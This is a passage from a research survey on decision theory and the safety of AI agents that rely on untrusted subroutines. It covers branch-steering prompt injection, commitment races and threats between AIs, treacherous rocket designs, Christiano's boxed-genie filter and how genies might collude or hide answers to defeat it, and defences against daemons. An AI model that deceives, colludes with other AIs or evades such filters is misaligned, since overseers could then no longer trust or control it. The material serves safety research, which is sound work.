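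Another approach is to restrict the subroutine's output. In FIDES, the quarantined model can be made to answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, which leaves no room for a hidden instruction. But the answer can still be false. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes an attack called branch steering, in which someone alters what the agent sees so that it takes a harmful branch of its own approved plan. For example, if the plan is to open a boiler's valve only when a web page shows high pressure, an attacker can lower the number on the page. The boiler then bursts because the agent, following its plan exactly, keeps the valve shut.

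*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also considers absolute noninterference too strong for a useful agent. It compares the agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. This separates the harm from obeying an attacker from the harm the plan already allowed. An altered pressure reading that contains no instruction would mislead the imaginary agent too, so an agent could meet this standard perfectly and still leave the valve shut.

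## If a computation cannot influence the decision, why run it?

If an agent has a proof that its decision procedure satisfies noninterference with respect to some subroutine, it will take the same action whatever the subroutine returns. It could therefore skip the subroutine for this decision to save electricity. But if the subroutine can affect the action, anyone who controls its answer, or can predict how the agent will respond to it, may be able to exploit the agent.

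A simple argument suggests that the agent should always prefer to use the computation's answer. Without the answer, the agent picks the action that is best on average. It could still take that action every time after seeing the answer, so a free and truthful answer can't lower its average payoff if the agent responds sensibly. But this argument assumes that the payoff depends only on the action and on facts that don't depend on how the agent uses the answer. That assumption fails if other agents decide what to do by predicting how this one will respond.

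### A game of Chicken

Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight wins if the other swerves, but if both go straight, they crash. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose A accurately simulates B before choosing. If B will swerve, A does best to go straight and get 1. If B will go straight, A does best to swerve, because losing 1 is better than losing 10. But if B knows A will respond like this, B can guarantee itself 1 by committing to go straight. A then loses 1 because it simulates B and responds to what it learns.

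Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes what happens when both sides see this advantage. The problem arises among agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether malicious behaviour created their present options. Such agents make threats when they expect to gain from them, and give in to credible ones. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns of the other's commitment. Kokotajlo stresses that "before" refers to what an agent has learned, not to clock time. If B commits on Monday and A commits on Tuesday without having learned about it, A has not given way to B.

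The drivers can each commit without knowing that the other has, and then they crash. Suppose A thinks there is a probability p that B has already committed to going straight. Otherwise, A expects B to swerve, either because B learns that A has committed or because neither has committed. A's expected payoff is 1 − 11p from committing and −p from waiting, so committing is better if p is below 1/10. If both drivers put p at 5 per cent, each expects 0.45 from committing and −0.05 from waiting, so both commit and get −10.

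An agent that refuses to run the simulation still faces pressure to commit. Soto points out that even vague thoughts about what B might do are a very crude simulation of B. An agent that worries about this has a reason to commit before thinking much about anything, and may commit to something foolish. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they use different formulas for a fair division. When they meet many years later, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war.

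One objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. Kokotajlo replies that software could commit to carrying out such threats much more easily, by altering its own code, and that people do fight terrible wars, especially when no authority is above them. He is not certain that the problem is big.

### Software that information cannot harm

Soto argued in 2024 that updateless choice probably won't solve the problem, even though an updateless agent can stick to its policy whatever it learns about B. On Soto's account, the agent faces a trade-off, because letting its actions depend on a fact helps it respond well but can also let others exploit it.

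A reader replied that it should be possible to design software that no information can harm, including information about mathematics. The reader's basic rule was to act on a piece of information if doing so helps, and otherwise to act as if one didn't know it. The reader suggested several ways to build this:

- Prove that the agent's decision theory never gives information a negative value.
- Flag a piece of information as one to ignore in a particular situation.
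- Do the thinking in a "cognitive sandbox", a separate program that returns only conclusions that are true and useful in the current situation. If it finds something harmful, it doesn't return it, and the agent moves on without asking why.
- Watch for cases where the agent calculates that it would be better off not knowing something. These show where its policy would misuse the information, so the agent can repair that part of the policy, perhaps with a binding commitment.

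The reader thought that ignoring information would be easy, and that the hard part was knowing when to do it.

Soto thought these approaches were all equivalent and gave one reply to all of them. If the procedure that decides which information to use depends on that information, others can influence the agent through the procedure. If it doesn't, the agent is just being updateless and isn't using the information.

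The reader's basic rule has this difficulty in Chicken. Suppose A would go straight if it knew nothing about B, and the simulation shows that B has committed to going straight. Swerving improves A's payoff from −10 to −1, so acting on the information helps. A therefore swerves, and B's commitment has worked. A could instead decide in advance what counts as helpful, taking into account how rivals will react to its rule. It might then ignore such commitments and go straight regardless, which would make the simulation useless.

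A sandbox would not help A much either. If the sandbox outputs "B will swerve" whenever that is true, and outputs nothing when B has committed, A can infer the commitment from the lack of output.

### Rules fixed in advance

Soto's reply is too strong if it means that a rule fixed in advance can't use any information. Suppose a subroutine reports both whether the road ahead is flooded and whether B will swerve. Before running it, A adopts the rule that it will turn back if the road is flooded and otherwise go straight, whatever B does. The subroutine is still useful because A's action depends on the flood report, and B can't make A swerve by committing to go straight. The procedure satisfies noninterference for the report about B but not for the report about the flood.

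Soto agrees that an updateless agent can decide in advance to let its actions depend on later information. But it has to choose which information to use while it still knows little, and it may choose badly. A's rule gives B a way to turn A back if B can flood the road, and it will cause many crashes if most rivals have already committed to going straight. Soto's argument therefore rules out a filter that is safe whatever the agent believes, but it does not exclude every fixed rule. He also grants that the reader's mechanisms might work for particular starting beliefs, possibly including ours.

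Yudkowsky objected that Soto had misdescribed updatelessness. He argued that a rational agent should never be afraid to learn something unless another agent is perversely punishing it for learning it. An updateless agent that learns something just responds in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto replied that he had partly caricatured updateless agents as "scared" of information, and that the real question is whether to let an action depend on a fact. The past self might have wanted a bad response because it had bad beliefs. Two updateless agents with different beliefs might also adopt policies that clash.

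Yudkowsky is right that simply running the simulation need not harm an agent that reliably sticks to a good policy, but this doesn't tell the agent how to find one. Soto also doubts that greater intelligence would automatically solve the problem. As a Go program improves, it finds it easier to beat a particular human but not a copy of itself. Coordination may be more like playing against a copy, because more intelligent agents also find cleverer ways to take more than their share.

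One commenter proposed that an agent should always update on the results of computations but be updateless about observations. This rule never discourages an agent from thinking, and the commenter was willing to accept some losses in return. Soto doubted that there is a sharp line between the two kinds of information, and worried that other agents would exploit anyone who followed the rule. The rule also would not contain subroutines, because the agent would update on all of their results.

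Yudkowsky's own approach to commitment races shows that an agent can respond to a rival's commitment without rewarding it. If the rival demands six dollars out of ten and the agent thinks five is fair, the agent accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The rival then averages slightly less than five dollars, and would have done better to ask for five. In the earlier example, B demands nine dollars, so A would accept with a probability slightly below 5/9. A's decision depends on the simulation, which violates noninterference, but B does not profit from the commitment.

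The same approach works in Chicken if A goes straight slightly more than one time in eleven when B has committed. B's average payoff then falls just below the 0 it would get if both swerved. A's own average also falls, to about −1.8, compared with −1 if it always swerved. This loss is worthwhile if it discourages enough rivals from committing, but it is wasted on a rival that committed without considering how A would respond. The two sides also need similar ideas of fairness. If B honestly thinks that six dollars is fair, the approach leaves both with nothing about a sixth of the time.

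Wei Dai, who first described updateless decision theory, did not know how to turn this reasoning into a general theory and was less confident that a good solution exists. Yudkowsky agreed there was a structural problem he couldn't resolve, and said he had been describing properties a solution should have.

### Letting an early stage choose

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Abram Demski, 2017) gives an algorithm for deciding in advance how to use later information. The algorithm uses a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The inductor works like a market in which traders bet on the statements.

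1. Run the inductor for a short time.
2. Use its early probabilities to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the inductor's later probabilities and returns an action.
3. Run the inductor for much longer.
4. Feed the later probabilities to the policy and take the action it returns.

The long computation can influence the action, but only in the way that the early stage chose.

For example, suppose a stranger makes the agent an offer that depends on the trillionth digit of pi. If the digit is even, the stranger asks for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it is odd, the stranger pays the agent $1,000, but only if the stranger predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been even. This is a version of counterfactual mugging. Before the agent computes the digit, it considers odd and even equally likely, so a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. Once it learns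 that the digit is even, paying looks like a pure loss. An agent that uses policy selection still pays if its early stage was too short to compute the digit.

Policy selection also helps in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. An agent that responds to the result of this simulation will take both boxes, so the predictor leaves the first box empty. With policy selection, the agent chooses its policy at an early stage, before it knows what the predictor will do, and it can work out that a policy of taking one box leads to a better prediction. If the predictor can reproduce this early stage, it puts $1,000,000 in the first box. The agent can then safely simulate the predictor, because its policy is to take one box whatever the simulation shows.

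The method depends heavily on how long the early stage runs. Suppose one digit of pi takes a million steps to compute and another takes 1,000. An early stage of 10,000 steps will choose to pay in the first case. In the second, it will have already computed the digit and will choose not to pay if the digit is even. An early stage of 500 steps would choose to pay in both cases, but it would have worse beliefs about everything else, including which policies are sensible. Demski considers this a real trade-off, offers no principled way to choose the length, and calls the method a "dirty hack".

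Adding more stages doesn't remove the trade-off. In *Predictable Exploration*, Demski had already considered a series of stages in which each decides how to use the next, and asked which was the earliest stage that people would be willing to give power. Richard Ngo later suggested a similar series in a comment on Demski's post. Soto answered that extra stages protect against more harmful information, but also put a more ignorant stage in charge. Demski replied to Ngo that it would be better to follow human intuitions about what to be updateless about. An agent could give up control to beings that we don't think exist if it ignores too much, or miss chances to cooperate if it ignores too little.

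Kokotajlo has since suggested a more cautious start, in which the agent keeps computing but avoids thinking in detail about what hostile agents might do until it has a better theory of bargaining. This blacklists one subject, and the agent needs to recognise which thoughts to postpone before it has followed them very far.

If both drivers in Chicken use policy selection, each may want a shorter early stage than the other, so that it chooses its policy before it can work out what the other will do. Demski has called this "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

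*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* also describes a problem that a shorter early stage does not solve. The agent occasionally tries a policy at random to learn about its effects, and a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it during such an experiment. Crossing at any other time is safe. But the agent can use Löb's theorem to convince itself that crossing is always a bad idea, much as in the example of the five and ten dollars. It then crosses only in experiments, and the explosions seem to confirm its belief. Demski had not checked the proof in detail, but was fairly sure that any early stage that keeps getting longer will eventually find this argument.

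### Committing before simulating

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposes instead that each side decide what to demand, commit to it, and only then simulate the other. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) On this view, A faces little time pressure, because it can think about its demand for as long as it likes before it looks at B. B gains nothing by threatening A, because A can no longer give in by the time it learns of the threat.

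The simulation is still useful after both sides have committed. If their demands leave part of a pie unclaimed, each side can use a backup commitment, also made in advance, to take some of the remainder. If the demands overlap, both sides follow a penalty rule. Suppose each demands 51 per cent. Each destroys anything the other takes above 49 per cent, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own final share falls below 51. Both end up with 47 per cent. Under the same rule, if both demand 60 per cent, each ends up with 20.

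The second part of the penalty discourages greedy demands. Without it, a side could demand 70 per cent at no risk. It would get 70 if the other side asked for only 30. If the other side asked for 51, the first side would still get 49, as much as any smaller demand could have got.

The proposal assumes that each side can avoid imagining the other accurately before it commits. On 13 April 2025, its author acknowledged this weakness and gave the proposal a 75 per cent chance of working. Three days later, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. A might do better by adding an exception to its commitment, under which it gives in to any rival that made an irreversible demand before that rival could have known about the exception. This saves A from damaging fights with such rivals, and it can't have encouraged their demands, because they didn't know about it. But if enough agents add the exception,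 a rival that blindly commits to an outrageous demand will get what it wants, and the race may start again.

Another participant argued that refusing an unfair demand punishes the earlier decision to make it, even if whoever made it no longer responds to anything. If agents reliably refuse, unfair commitments should become less common. The proposal's author thought this might be correct. A simple rival can't simulate a much more complex agent, but it may still anticipate the agent's refusal if the reasoning behind it is simple. The author still thought the penalty rule could keep a small overlap between demands from becoming a disaster.

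### Revising an early commitment

An agent that commits early may later think of a possibility it had never considered. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a proposal from 2023, lets the agent revise its original beliefs as though they had included that possibility from the start, then follow whichever policy is best under the revised beliefs. The agent does not abandon its policy just because it learns which of the possibilities it had already considered is true.

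The driver thought that 5 per cent of rivals had committed to going straight, so it committed as well. If it meets one of those rivals, it keeps its commitment and crashes, because it had already allowed for that risk. But if it realises for the first time that some cars have broken steering and can't swerve, it drops its commitment. Had it thought of this at the start, it would have estimated that 15 per cent of rivals would go straight, and committing would have been worth −0.65 on average, compared with −0.15 for waiting.

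Soto does not think this removes the trade-off. He sees the work as exploring which partial commitments look good given what we now know about game theory. A defender of the proposal replied that if the agent knows of a specific reason why staying open-minded would be harmful, such as other agents punishing it, the proposal can itself recommend stopping. If the agent knows of no such reason, it would be arbitrary to assume that open-mindedness does more harm than good. The reply is reasonable, but a rival might still gain by choosing which new possibilities to bring to the agent's attention.

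Another approach is to make clashes between commitments less harmful, given that some will happen. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60 per cent before seeing the other's. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that makes them all better off, whatever strategies they started with. The rough idea is to reduce the harm from conflict but bargain as though that harm were unchanged.

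In Chicken, both drivers could fit bumpers that reduce the loss from a crash from 10 to 3. If they decide whether to commit as though the loss were still 10, they crash as often as before but lose less each time. If they take the bumpers into account, committing becomes worthwhile whenever p is below 1/3 instead of 1/10, so they may crash more often. To be sure of the benefit, each driver has to ignore what it knows about the bumpers when it decides whether to commit.

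## Can the agent check a subroutine's answer instead of trusting it?

Suppose an agent asks an untrusted subroutine for the prime factors of 8,051, and the subroutine returns 83 and 97. The agent can confirm the answer with one multiplication, whereas finding the factors itself by trying each prime in turn would have taken 23 divisions. The gap grows quickly with the size of the number. Multiplying two primes of several hundred digits takes a small fraction of a second, while much internet encryption depends on nobody being able to recover such primes from their product.

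This arrangement does not satisfy noninterference, because the agent uses what the subroutine returns. But the agent doesn't have to trust the subroutine or understand how it works, since a wrong answer will fail the multiplication check.

### Programs that check other programs

Some answers are harder to test. If a subroutine claims that a puzzle has no solution, for example, the agent has no solution to test. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) describes a general approach that covers some of these cases. The checker is given an input x and a program P that is supposed to compute some function, and it may also run P on other inputs it chooses. It must almost always accept P's answer for x if P is right on every input, and almost always reject it if P is wrong on x. If P is right on x but wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject the answer.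 The checker must also take much less time than the original computation, so it can't simply recompute the answer.

In one example, P has to decide whether two networks of dots joined by lines are the same network with the dots relabelled. If P answers yes, the checker can ask P further questions until it has a matching between the dots, then compare the lines.

If P answers no, the checker secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two networks, shuffles its labels, and asks P whether the result is the same as the first network. If the networks differ, a correct P will answer yes for copies of the first and no for copies of the second. If they are the same, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which one was picked, so P fails the check half the time. Its chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million.

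The general definition assumes that P's answers do not depend on earlier questions. A daemon might record the questions and fit its answers to them. This wouldn't help it with the coins, because each toss is new and secret, but it could defeat a checker that only looks for contradictions between answers. The agent can prevent this by restarting the subroutine from the same state before each question.

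A project description on Grantome, a database of research grants, contrasts checking with formal verification, which establishes before a program runs that it is correct on all inputs. A checker gives a probabilistic guarantee about one input. This weaker guarantee may be the only one available for a program that an agent found by search and cannot read.

### A treacherous design that flies

A check confirms only the property it tests for, and a hostile subroutine can choose everything else about its answer. An agent faces this difficulty in Taylor's rocket example, from *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, when it asks a simulated civilisation for a rocket design.

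Let F(x) be 1 if design x flies, meaning that its hash starts with 100 zeros, and 0 otherwise. Let T(x) be its first bit, which is 1 if it is treacherous. The agent cares more about flight than about honesty, while the civilisation wants both flight and treachery. The argument needs only this order of preferences, and the following illustrative payoffs fit it:

agent's payoff = 2F(x) − T(x)

civilisation's payoff = F(x) + T(x)

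| Design that the agent launches | Agent | Civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Flies, honest | 2 | 1 |
| Flies, treacherous | 1 | 2 |
| Does not fly, honest | 0 | 0 |
| Does not fly, treacherous | −1 | 1 |

Checking whether a design flies takes a single hash, but a machine trying a billion billion designs a second would need about 40,000 years, on average, to find one that does. The civilisation already knows two such designs, one honest and one treacherous.

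Suppose the agent follows causal decision theory, which compares actions by what they cause and treats everything else as fixed. Once the treacherous design has arrived, the agent can't change which design the civilisation sent. Launching it is worth 1 to the agent. If the agent refuses it, the best it can do is launch some honest string that almost certainly won't fly, which is worth 0. So it launches the treacherous design. The civilisation can foresee this, and gets 2 instead of the 1 it would have got by sending the honest design.

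The agent loses a point even though its checks work perfectly, because the civilisation knows how it will respond.

### Refusing in advance

If the agent has a fixed policy of refusing treacherous designs, the civilisation gets 0 from sending the treacherous design and 1 from sending the honest one. If the civilisation knows about the policy, it sends the honest design, and the agent gets 2. As in the earlier example of the blackmailing researcher, refusing benefits the agent because someone predicts it.

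This depends on the civilisation preferring an honest rocket to no rocket. Taylor suggests that the civilisation could have an interest in supplying a working design, since one that fails would not serve its purposes either. But if it cares only about treacherous rockets, it has no reason to send the honest design, and the agent gets 0 instead of 1 by following its policy.

The civilisation may also ignore the agent's policy, either because it can't work it out or because it made its own commitment first. Suppose the agent assigns probability q to the civilisation responding to the policy, and expects it to send the treacherous design otherwise. Refusing is worth 2q on average and accepting is worth 1, so refusing is better only if q is above one half.

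Yudkowsky's approach to unfair demands does better here. The agent could accept a treacherous design with a probability slightly below one half. The civilisation then gets just under 1 on average from sending such a design, so a responsive civilisation still prefers to send the honest one. Against an unresponsive civilisation, the agent gets about 0.5 instead of nothing. This policy beats always accepting if q is above about one third. But to set the probability, the agent needs to know how much the civilisation values each kind of rocket.

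All these policies require the agent to recognise treachery. In the toy model, it only has to read one bit. In Taylor's fuller story, a treacherous design might include robots programmed to pursue the civilisation's values, and the agent could miss them among millions of parts. It can't carry out a threat to refuse treacherous designs if it can't identify them. It could refuse every design it doesn't fully understand, but then it might never get a rocket.

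### Learning what the subroutine knows

Taylor is mainly interested in why the agent has to ask at all. It seems odd that an agent could design better rockets by thinking about aliens who are thinking about rockets than by thinking about rockets directly. In the model, this happens only because the civilisation knows which pair of designs fly, a logical fact that the agent doesn't know.

If the agent knew the pair too, it would pick the honest design and get 2. It would not need the civilisation's message, so the civilisation could not manipulate it. Taylor argues that the agent should in principle be able to learn everything the civilisation knows, because the agent is running the simulation.

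If checking a design takes little compute, that could help the agent search the simulation's memory for designs. Suppose the simulation occupies a billion bits of memory and stores both designs there as plain text. The agent can find both by applying the flight test to the string that begins at each position, which takes about a billion hashes. But a civilisation that expected this search could hide the honest design by encrypting it or storing it in scattered pieces.

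Taylor suggests that somebody might design an algorithm for reasoning about logical facts that takes into account every logical fact computed while it runs. Its subagents would then have no information that it lacked. The logical inductors that Demski used for policy selection don't have this property, because a trader's information reaches the inductor only through the trader's bets.

*Open question* gives a reason to think that the useful knowledge is at least there to extract. A daemon that solves a problem has to do the work of solving it, so it must contain a smaller circuit that does only that work. In the earlier example of a 1,200-gate daemon, that circuit consists of the 1,000 gates that predict the weather. An agent that could find those gates and run them alone would get the forecasts without the scheming.

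Finding them may take too much computation. One of Taylor's commenters imagines an agent that would need about 2^n steps to solve a problem exactly. The agent has found an algorithm that approximates the answer in about n² steps, but with a small bias of unknown direction. If n is 60, the approximation takes about 3,600 steps and the exact solution about 10^18. The commenter thought it would make sense for the agent to treat the fast algorithm as a hostile agent that knows things the first agent doesn't.

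Another participant replied that the agent must have some reason to believe that the algorithm approximates the right answer, and that the same reason might let it extract the knowledge built into the algorithm. The first response was that this might take a similarly unreasonable time. Another comment suggested that extraction is probably possible but conflicts with running efficiently, and compared the question to famous unsolved problems about whether some computations are inherently slow. Nobody in the discussion proves that this conflict exists, but the added time is a serious objection, since the agent uses the fast algorithm because the slow one would take too long.

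Taylor describes one way the whole approach could be impossible. Simulating agents with other values might be the most efficient way to learn certain facts that have nothing to do with those agents, and there might be no way to use their thoughts directly. This would be an exception to the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that an agent of any level of intelligence can have more or less any goal, because the most efficient reasoner would have to contain an agent with the wrong goals.

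### Leaving only one acceptable answer

Unlike the rocket, the factorisation of 8,051 has only one correct answer, because a number has only one set of prime factors. The agent can test with little computation whether 83 and 97 are prime. The subroutine can either supply those two numbers or fail, and its goals can't affect the answer in any other way.

A subroutine that designs rockets can choose among many working designs. Suppose designs are 200 bits long, and about 2^100 of the 2^200 possible designs will fly. A subroutine that had a list of them all could use its choice to send about 100 bits of information, or could search for the design that would do the agent the most harm.

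Paul Christiano proposed a way to remove this freedom in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010). He imagines a brilliant genie that wants to destroy humanity. It is trapped in a bottle, and a filter examines everything it says. The bottle's owner can release the genie into another world or destroy it, and the genie cares about this choice more than anything else. The owner can also summon new genies at will.

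If the filter passes on any valid proof of a theorem, the proof might contain a hidden threat or message. Christiano therefore has the filter keep the proof and report only whether it received one. The report always comes after exactly ten minutes, so the genie can't send a signal through its timing. The owner releases the genie if it produces a proof and destroys it otherwise.

The owner asks the first genie for a proof one symbol long, the next for a proof two symbols long, and so on until one succeeds. Suppose this happens at 1,000 binary symbols. The owner then asks a new genie for a proof of that length that begins with 0. If it fails, the owner asks another for one that begins with 1, and continues this way until the owner knows the whole proof. No genie can make the filter report a proof that it hasn't supplied. If every genie does its best, the owner gets the shortest proof that the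 genies can find, and the first in alphabetical order among those of that length. The commenter jimrandomh explained that the aim is to stop the genie from optimising a correct answer for anything besides correctness.

This method can take two questions for every bit of the proof. Christiano describes a faster one that needs about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long. The owner adds random constraints, each satisfied by half of all possible answers. If 2^100 rocket designs would fly, 100 such constraints would leave about one. The owner finds the right number of constraints by binary search and, when only one design can pass, asks for the whole answer.

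The result is close to a random choice among the acceptable answers, which helps even when the agent can't recognise a trap. Suppose one working design in a million contains a trap that no test would find. A hostile subroutine that could choose freely would return that design, but a random choice would almost always avoid it. Christiano warned that this gives no protection if nearly every acceptable answer is dangerous, as might be the case for some cures for cancer.

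### Genies that lie for one another

The scheme has a gap, because the filter can confirm that a genie has found an answer but not that it has failed to find one. In the rocket example, honest designs begin with 0 and treacherous ones with 1. Suppose the owner asks for a working design that begins with 0, and the genie knows one but keeps silent. The owner destroys this genie and asks the next for a design that begins with 1. From then on, every genie can answer truthfully and still lead the owner to the treacherous design.

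Yudkowsky and Nesov objected that the genies might coordinate in this way without communicating, because each can predict what the others will do. Christiano replied that the silent genie would have to accept the worst possible fate for the benefit of the others, who could do nothing for it afterwards. Wei Dai then asked whether the genies might commit before they knew which of them would lose.

Suppose there are 100 genies, and the plan needs one to keep silent. Each genie values its own release at 10 points and humanity's defeat at 1. A genie that already knows it must keep silent loses 9 points by doing so. But before any of them knows which one must keep silent, a policy of keeping silent when necessary is worth 0.9 points to each on average, so updateless genies would adopt it.

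The calculation changes if the genies value their own release above everything else, as jimrandomh thought the scheme assumed. Even a 1 per cent risk of destruction would then outweigh any gain to the others. But jimrandomh doubted that a real AI would have such preferences. For example, a genie might expect that a later takeover of the world could undo its punishment. Christiano eventually added a note to *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all" and referring readers to the objections.

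Another commenter had suggested asking only questions that already have a single right answer, such as the prime factors of a number. The genies can then withhold the answer by coordinating to stay silent, but they can't replace it with a worse one. Random constraints don't give the same protection, because the owner relies on the genies to learn how many to add. If 100 constraints are needed and the genies pretend they can satisfy only 60, the last genie can choose from about 2^40 designs.

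The filter also has to be correct. One reader argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes a secure filter impossible. Others pointed out that the theorem limits which statements a system can prove, and that checking the steps of a given proof is still simple. Ordinary bugs are a more realistic worry. One participant estimated that very good code has about one error per 10,000 lines, which would give a 500-line checker about a 5 per cent chance of containing one. A hostile subroutine could search for an error that an honest one might never trigger.

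### What an immune system costs

Taylor later gave up the general claim that daemons are no problem for ideal agents. An agent that can't always extract what its subagents know will need defences against them, which Taylor calls an immune system.

In Taylor's rough model, an agent is a tree. The main goal is at the top, subagents with narrower goals are on the next level, and each of these has subagents of its own. If each step down has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting the goal, a subagent ten steps from the top has about a 10 per cent chance of working towards a corrupted goal.

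The agent could reduce the risk by devoting more resources to security at every level. Taylor compares this to a world that spends 10 per cent more to protect itself from its nations, while each nation spends 10 per cent more to protect itself from its cities, and so on down to the parts of living cells. The increases multiply because the guards at each level also consist of parts that need guarding. With ten levels, the total is 1.1^10, or about 2.6 times the original amount. With twenty, it is about 6.7 times. If each level instead added 10 per cent of the original amount, the totals would be 2 and 3 times that amount.

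The 10 per cent figure is only an illustration, and the real overhead depends on what each level has to check. Multiplying two large primes adds almost nothing to the computation needed to find them, whereas searching a rocket for hostile robots might take more work than designing it. Taylor was not sure how realistic the model was. But an agent that needs 6.7 times as much computation would be at a severe disadvantage against a rival that risks trusting unchecked answers.

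Taylor suspected that at least one defence doesn't make an agent less competitive, because any successful replacement would need it too. Daemons that take over an agent need protection from their own daemons, or they will lose control in turn. Cancer can take over a whale, for example, but it can't gather food, and anything that could live as a whale does would also have to resist cancer.

This assumes that the sequence of takeovers ends with an agent that can defend itself. One reply suggested that the sequence might never end, with each daemon vulnerable to daemons of its own. A sophisticated daemon could accept that its own daemons will sometimes displace it, because on average it gains as much by displacing others. Daemons that invested in defence would have an advantage, but they would also be slower, and strong enough competition inside the agent might eliminate them for that.

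If so, efficient agents would pursue some compromise among the goals that efficient daemons tend to have, whatever goals designers gave the agents. People could not prevent this directly. They might have to agree among themselves not to build such an agent until they had confirmed that its daemons would give them enough in return. The reply's author found this idea radically confusing.

The same author thought the overhead was quite unlikely to be an unrecoverable problem today, even if it grew with the logarithm of an agent's complexity. But overhead that keeps growing, however slowly, would rule out a proof that a protected agent always stays within a fixed factor of the most efficient unprotected one.

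## Can an untrusted hypothesis be given only limited influence?

An agent can check a factorisation before using it, but it usually can't check a forecast until the event happens. For example, it learns whether the boiler's pressure was high only after it has decided about the valve. It also can't ignore its hypotheses, because it needs them to make a forecast. But it can try to limit how much any one hypothesis influences the decision.

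Ordinary Bayesian weighting limits the total error that a hypothesis can cause, but not the harm from any single error. For example, the hostile hypothesis that had 1,024 times the weight of the true one loses that weight only after the boiler has burst.

A hypothesis with little weight can also control a decision if the stakes are lopsided. Suppose a burst boiler costs $100 million and opening the valve costs $10,000. The agent should open the valve whenever the probability of high pressure is above 1 in 10,000, so a hypothesis with 1 per cent of the weight can make the agent open it by predicting high pressure. A cap on weight would have to be extremely low to prevent this.

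### Acting only on agreement

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give each plausible hypothesis a veto instead of a vote. Their learner, called the imitator, tries to act as a demonstrator would, such as an experienced boiler operator. Each hypothesis gives probabilities for the demonstrator's next action, based on everything that has happened so far. At every step, the imitator either acts or asks the demonstrator to act, and it updates its weights only on the demonstrator's own choices. It works as follows:

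1. Rank the hypotheses by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those above it, where α is a small number chosen in advance.
2. Give each action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives it.
3. Use the probability left over to ask the demonstrator.

Suppose the imitator has kept two hypotheses. One gives actions a and b probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives each 0.5. The imitator takes a with probability 0.5, takes b with probability 0.1, and asks the demonstrator with probability 0.4. If the first hypothesis is true, the demonstrator's answers add 0.36 to a and 0.04 to b. The totals are 0.86 and 0.14, compared with 0.9 and 0.1 if the demonstrator had acted alone.

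Action b is now 1.4 times as likely. In general, if the imitator asks with probability θ and has kept the true hypothesis, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator. An action the demonstrator would never take still has probability zero, however many hostile hypotheses assign it a high probability.

On the day of the boiler decision, the true hypothesis predicts that the operator will open the valve, and the hostile one predicts that he or she will leave it shut. The lowest probability for each action is zero, so the imitator asks, and the operator opens the valve. The hostile hypothesis has 1,024 times the weight of the true one, but it can only make the imitator ask, provided that α is small enough. The true hypothesis has 1/1,025 of the weight, so the imitator keeps it if α is 1/10,000. If α is 1/1,000, the imitator drops it and leaves the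 valve shut without asking.

Cohen and colleagues tried the rule on an invented travel adviser who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants "yes" to each choice with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives about half a million hypotheses. A client quits once the recommendations fit some other pattern 100 times better than the right one. In 20 runs of about 12,000 requests each, the imitator asked an average of 487 questions per run, and no client quit.

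### What the theorems guarantee

Earlier theorems about imitation relied on the environment restarting. Cohen and colleagues assume a single run with no resets, which suits an agent with only one boiler. Their main assumption is that the mixture includes the true hypothesis about the demonstrator, with some starting weight w.

The chance that the imitator ever drops the true hypothesis is then at most α/w. If w is 1/1,000 and α is 1/100,000, this is at most 1 per cent. The reason is similar to why a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching $100. It would take a similar run of luck for false hypotheses to reduce the true one's weight enough for the imitator to drop it.

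The imitator also asks less and less often. Let θ be the probability of asking at each step, and let A be the number of available actions. The expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

A × (24/w + 12) / α³.

Because this is finite, θ must shrink towards zero, although the questions may never stop. As long as the true hypothesis is kept, the imitator's own action probabilities also converge on the demonstrator's.

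The limit is very loose. For the travel adviser, it is about 10^50 if all the hypotheses start with equal weight, but the actual runs needed only a few hundred questions. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α "unfortunate" and are unsure whether anyone can improve it.

The theorem about harm also assumes fairness, which means that the environment and the demonstrator respond to what the imitator does, but not to whether it asked. Over ten steps, the factor of 1 + θ can make a sequence of events at most 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely. A disaster that the demonstrator would cause once in a billion runs then has a probability of at most about one in a million, apart from the small chance that the imitator drops the true hypothesis.

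Repeated doubling soon makes this argument useless, so for long runs the theorem relies on questions becoming rare. It shows that as the demonstrator becomes less likely to cause a disaster, the imitator's probability of causing it also falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. Suppose there are two actions and 100 steps, with w at 1/2 and α at 1/200. For the theorem to keep the imitator's probability of disaster below 1 per cent, the demonstrator's must be below about 1 in 10^43,000. The doubling argument gives a better bound here, requiring only about 1 in 10^32. The theorem is therefore useful in practice mostly for disasters that the demonstrator would never cause.

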